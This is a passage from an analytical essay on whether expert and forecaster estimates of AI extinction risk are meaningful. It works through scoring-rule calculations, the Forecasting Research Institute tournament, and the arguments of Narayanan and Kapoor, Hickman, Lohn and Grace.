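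Faster progress could also raise or lower that part. It leaves people less time to work out how to control powerful systems, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But people would also gain experience with such systems sooner, which could be reassuring or alarming.

The tournament offers a more direct test. If accurate forecasters had tended to give low estimates of long-term risk, that would have been a reason to believe those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of extinction and made the worst predictions about AI tests, but this does not support higher estimates, because participants who predicted better did not, on the whole, see more danger.

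The superforecasters' figure may still be low partly because they expect powerful AI to arrive later than domain experts do, which would leave fewer years before 2100 in which it could do harm. Asked whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

### How many questions it takes to catch an exaggerator

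Narayanan and Kapoor argue mathematically that track records can't settle whether AI researchers can forecast. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, on questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent. F is the better forecaster, and the argument depends on how many questions they must answer before F has a 95 percent chance of the higher score.

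The number of questions needed to detect systematic overestimation of rare risks depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score on each question is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier rule, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower is better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detection would take around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

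The calculation behind these figures is roughly

N = 2.7 × V / D²,

where N is the number of questions, D is F's average advantage per question, and V is the variance of the difference between the two scores. (The 2.7 is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 95 percent chance of winning.)

F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 0.0025, so D, the average over all questions, is only 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the variance of each forecaster's score at about 0.1, which makes V 0.2 and N roughly 860 million. They get a hundred million because they leave out the constants. For the Brier rule, the same steps give an N of about five trillion.

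V is large because, in the essay, F and G answer different questions. F may get a set full of upsets while G gets an easy one, and it takes an enormous number of questions for such luck to even out. But tournament organisers can give everyone the same questions. Wherever F and G agree, an upset then changes both scores by the same amount, so its effect cancels when the scores are compared.

#### The same questions for both forecasters

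Take a question whose true probability p is below 1 percent, so that F says p and G says 0.01.

- If the event happens, which has probability p, G scores better by ln(0.01 / p).
- If it doesn't happen, F scores better by about 0.01 − p.

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 0.01, F gains 0.005 per question from events that don't happen and loses 0.0025 from events that do. The net advantage D is therefore 0.0025. The variance V also comes to about 0.0025, nearly all of it from the few events that happen. So if every question has a true probability below 1 percent,

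N = 2.7 × 0.0025 / 0.0025² = 1,080.

If the true probabilities are spread over the whole range, as in the essay, only one question in a hundred separates the two forecasters. D and V are then both a hundred times smaller, and N is 108,000. The Brier rule gives similar numbers, about 80,000 in this case and about 800 when every question separates the forecasters. Because so few of the events happen, the formula slightly underestimates how many questions are needed, but a hundred thousand and a thousand are roughly right.

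| | Different questions (the essay's estimate) | Same questions | Same questions, all below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule | 100 million | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Brier rule | 1 trillion | about 80,000 | about 800 |

Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone assigns a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1 percent were correct, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none happened.

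The claim that exaggeration is undetectable is therefore mathematically wrong, but detecting it is still hard in practice. It would take a thousand settled questions about unlikely events, and the tournament had only 172 questions of all kinds, 38 of which had answers after three years. The events would also have to be largely independent, and rare catastrophes in the same period may not be.

A larger test would also leave the reference class problem unsolved. A forecaster who had correctly estimated the probabilities of a thousand rare floods, bankruptcies and equipment failures would have shown real skill with small probabilities. But, as with the earlier question about aliens and elections, no number of such forecasts can show whether that skill extends to superintelligent machines. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on the scoring argument.

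#### The penalty for saying zero

They also suspect that scoring rules raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think it is rational for an uncertain forecaster to report the higher end of a range.

The rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent should report about 3.4 percent. This is far above the middle value of 0.1 percent, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the overall chance of the event given the person's beliefs. The incentive can't have affected the AI Impacts surveys, because nobody scored the respondents and they all received the same payment.

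### The case for stating probabilities anyway

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", readers can't tell whether that means one in a hundred or one in a billion. Numbers make the disagreement visible, and later changes to them show which evidence each side considers important.

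Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at about one in a million, and who sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The inconsistency helps Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only "negligible" and then "worrying".

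Hickman's main example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent by 11 February 2022, while newspapers and officials gave contradictory signals. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasting an unusual event, but it is weak evidence that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction, because wars have many precedents and the outcome was known within weeks.

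Hickman also suggests tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI's progress and trusting them less when they dismiss it as hype. That seems sensible for claims about progress, but the tournament's near-zero correlations so far suggest that such a record won't help much in judging claims about extinction.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Another proposal is to stop reducing risk to a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

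Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for something, and the higher one Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. For AI, an expert would divide 100 percent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The ordinary probability is then

C / (C + N),

which leaves out the ignorance altogether. Applied to the surveys' median of 5 percent, this shows how little the number reveals about the person who gave it.

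| | Catastrophe (C) | No catastrophe (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident respondent | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Bewildered respondent | 0.1% | 1.9% | 98% | 5% | 98.1% |

AI Impacts' questions don't distinguish a respondent who believes, with reasons, that AI is probably safe from one who has almost no evidence either way. A government might want to treat their answers very differently. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability of an outcome, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

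These questions would suit a future survey. They would address some of the doubts about offhand answers, since respondents with no real view could say so, but they wouldn't make the experts any better informed. Lohn concedes that the new figures are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them.

Combining different people's answers is also harder than taking a median. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent, because each expert adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will occur, the combined figure is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula. Researchers who used this method in a survey would need to explain how they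 combined the answers, or critics would have a new and better reason to call the results arbitrary.

In Lohn's approach, admitting ignorance lowers Belief in a catastrophe but raises its Plausibility, because the danger is harder to rule out when less is known about AI. Lohn expects that some of the resulting figures could be "alarmingly large", which sceptics may not like.

### What the survey answers are evidence of

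Katja Grace accepts much of what the critics say about accuracy. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses, and recommends responding with urgent, dedicated research rather than acting on the exact numbers. But Grace mainly uses the answers as evidence that AI researchers are not confident of safety, and that use doesn't depend on accurate forecasts.

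Researchers' lack of confidence that AI is safe is much easier to measure than the risk itself. Asking doctors is enough to find out whether they agree that a drug is harmless, even if none of them can estimate the rate of side effects. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Showing that their forecasts are unreliable would not be a reason to think they privately agree that AI is safe.

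Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with aliens doesn't undermine this use of the survey either. If two computer scientists predicted an alien landing, people would rightly ask for evidence and ignore the number. The number would still be worth little if half of all astronomers gave a landing a 5 percent chance, but it would be strange not to ask what had worried them. Asking AI researchers the same question might reveal no good evidence. Most of AI Impacts' respondents had not thought much about the social effects of such machines, so many may have only a general sense that powerful technology is dangerous.

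Grace also argues that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on someone's view of its benefits and harms, even if nobody states that view. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. That is good advice when such policies exist, but it involves testing them only at the low end of the range. A government that accepts it doesn't know the risk should also ask how a policy would perform if the risk were high, and their argument gives no reason to skip that question.
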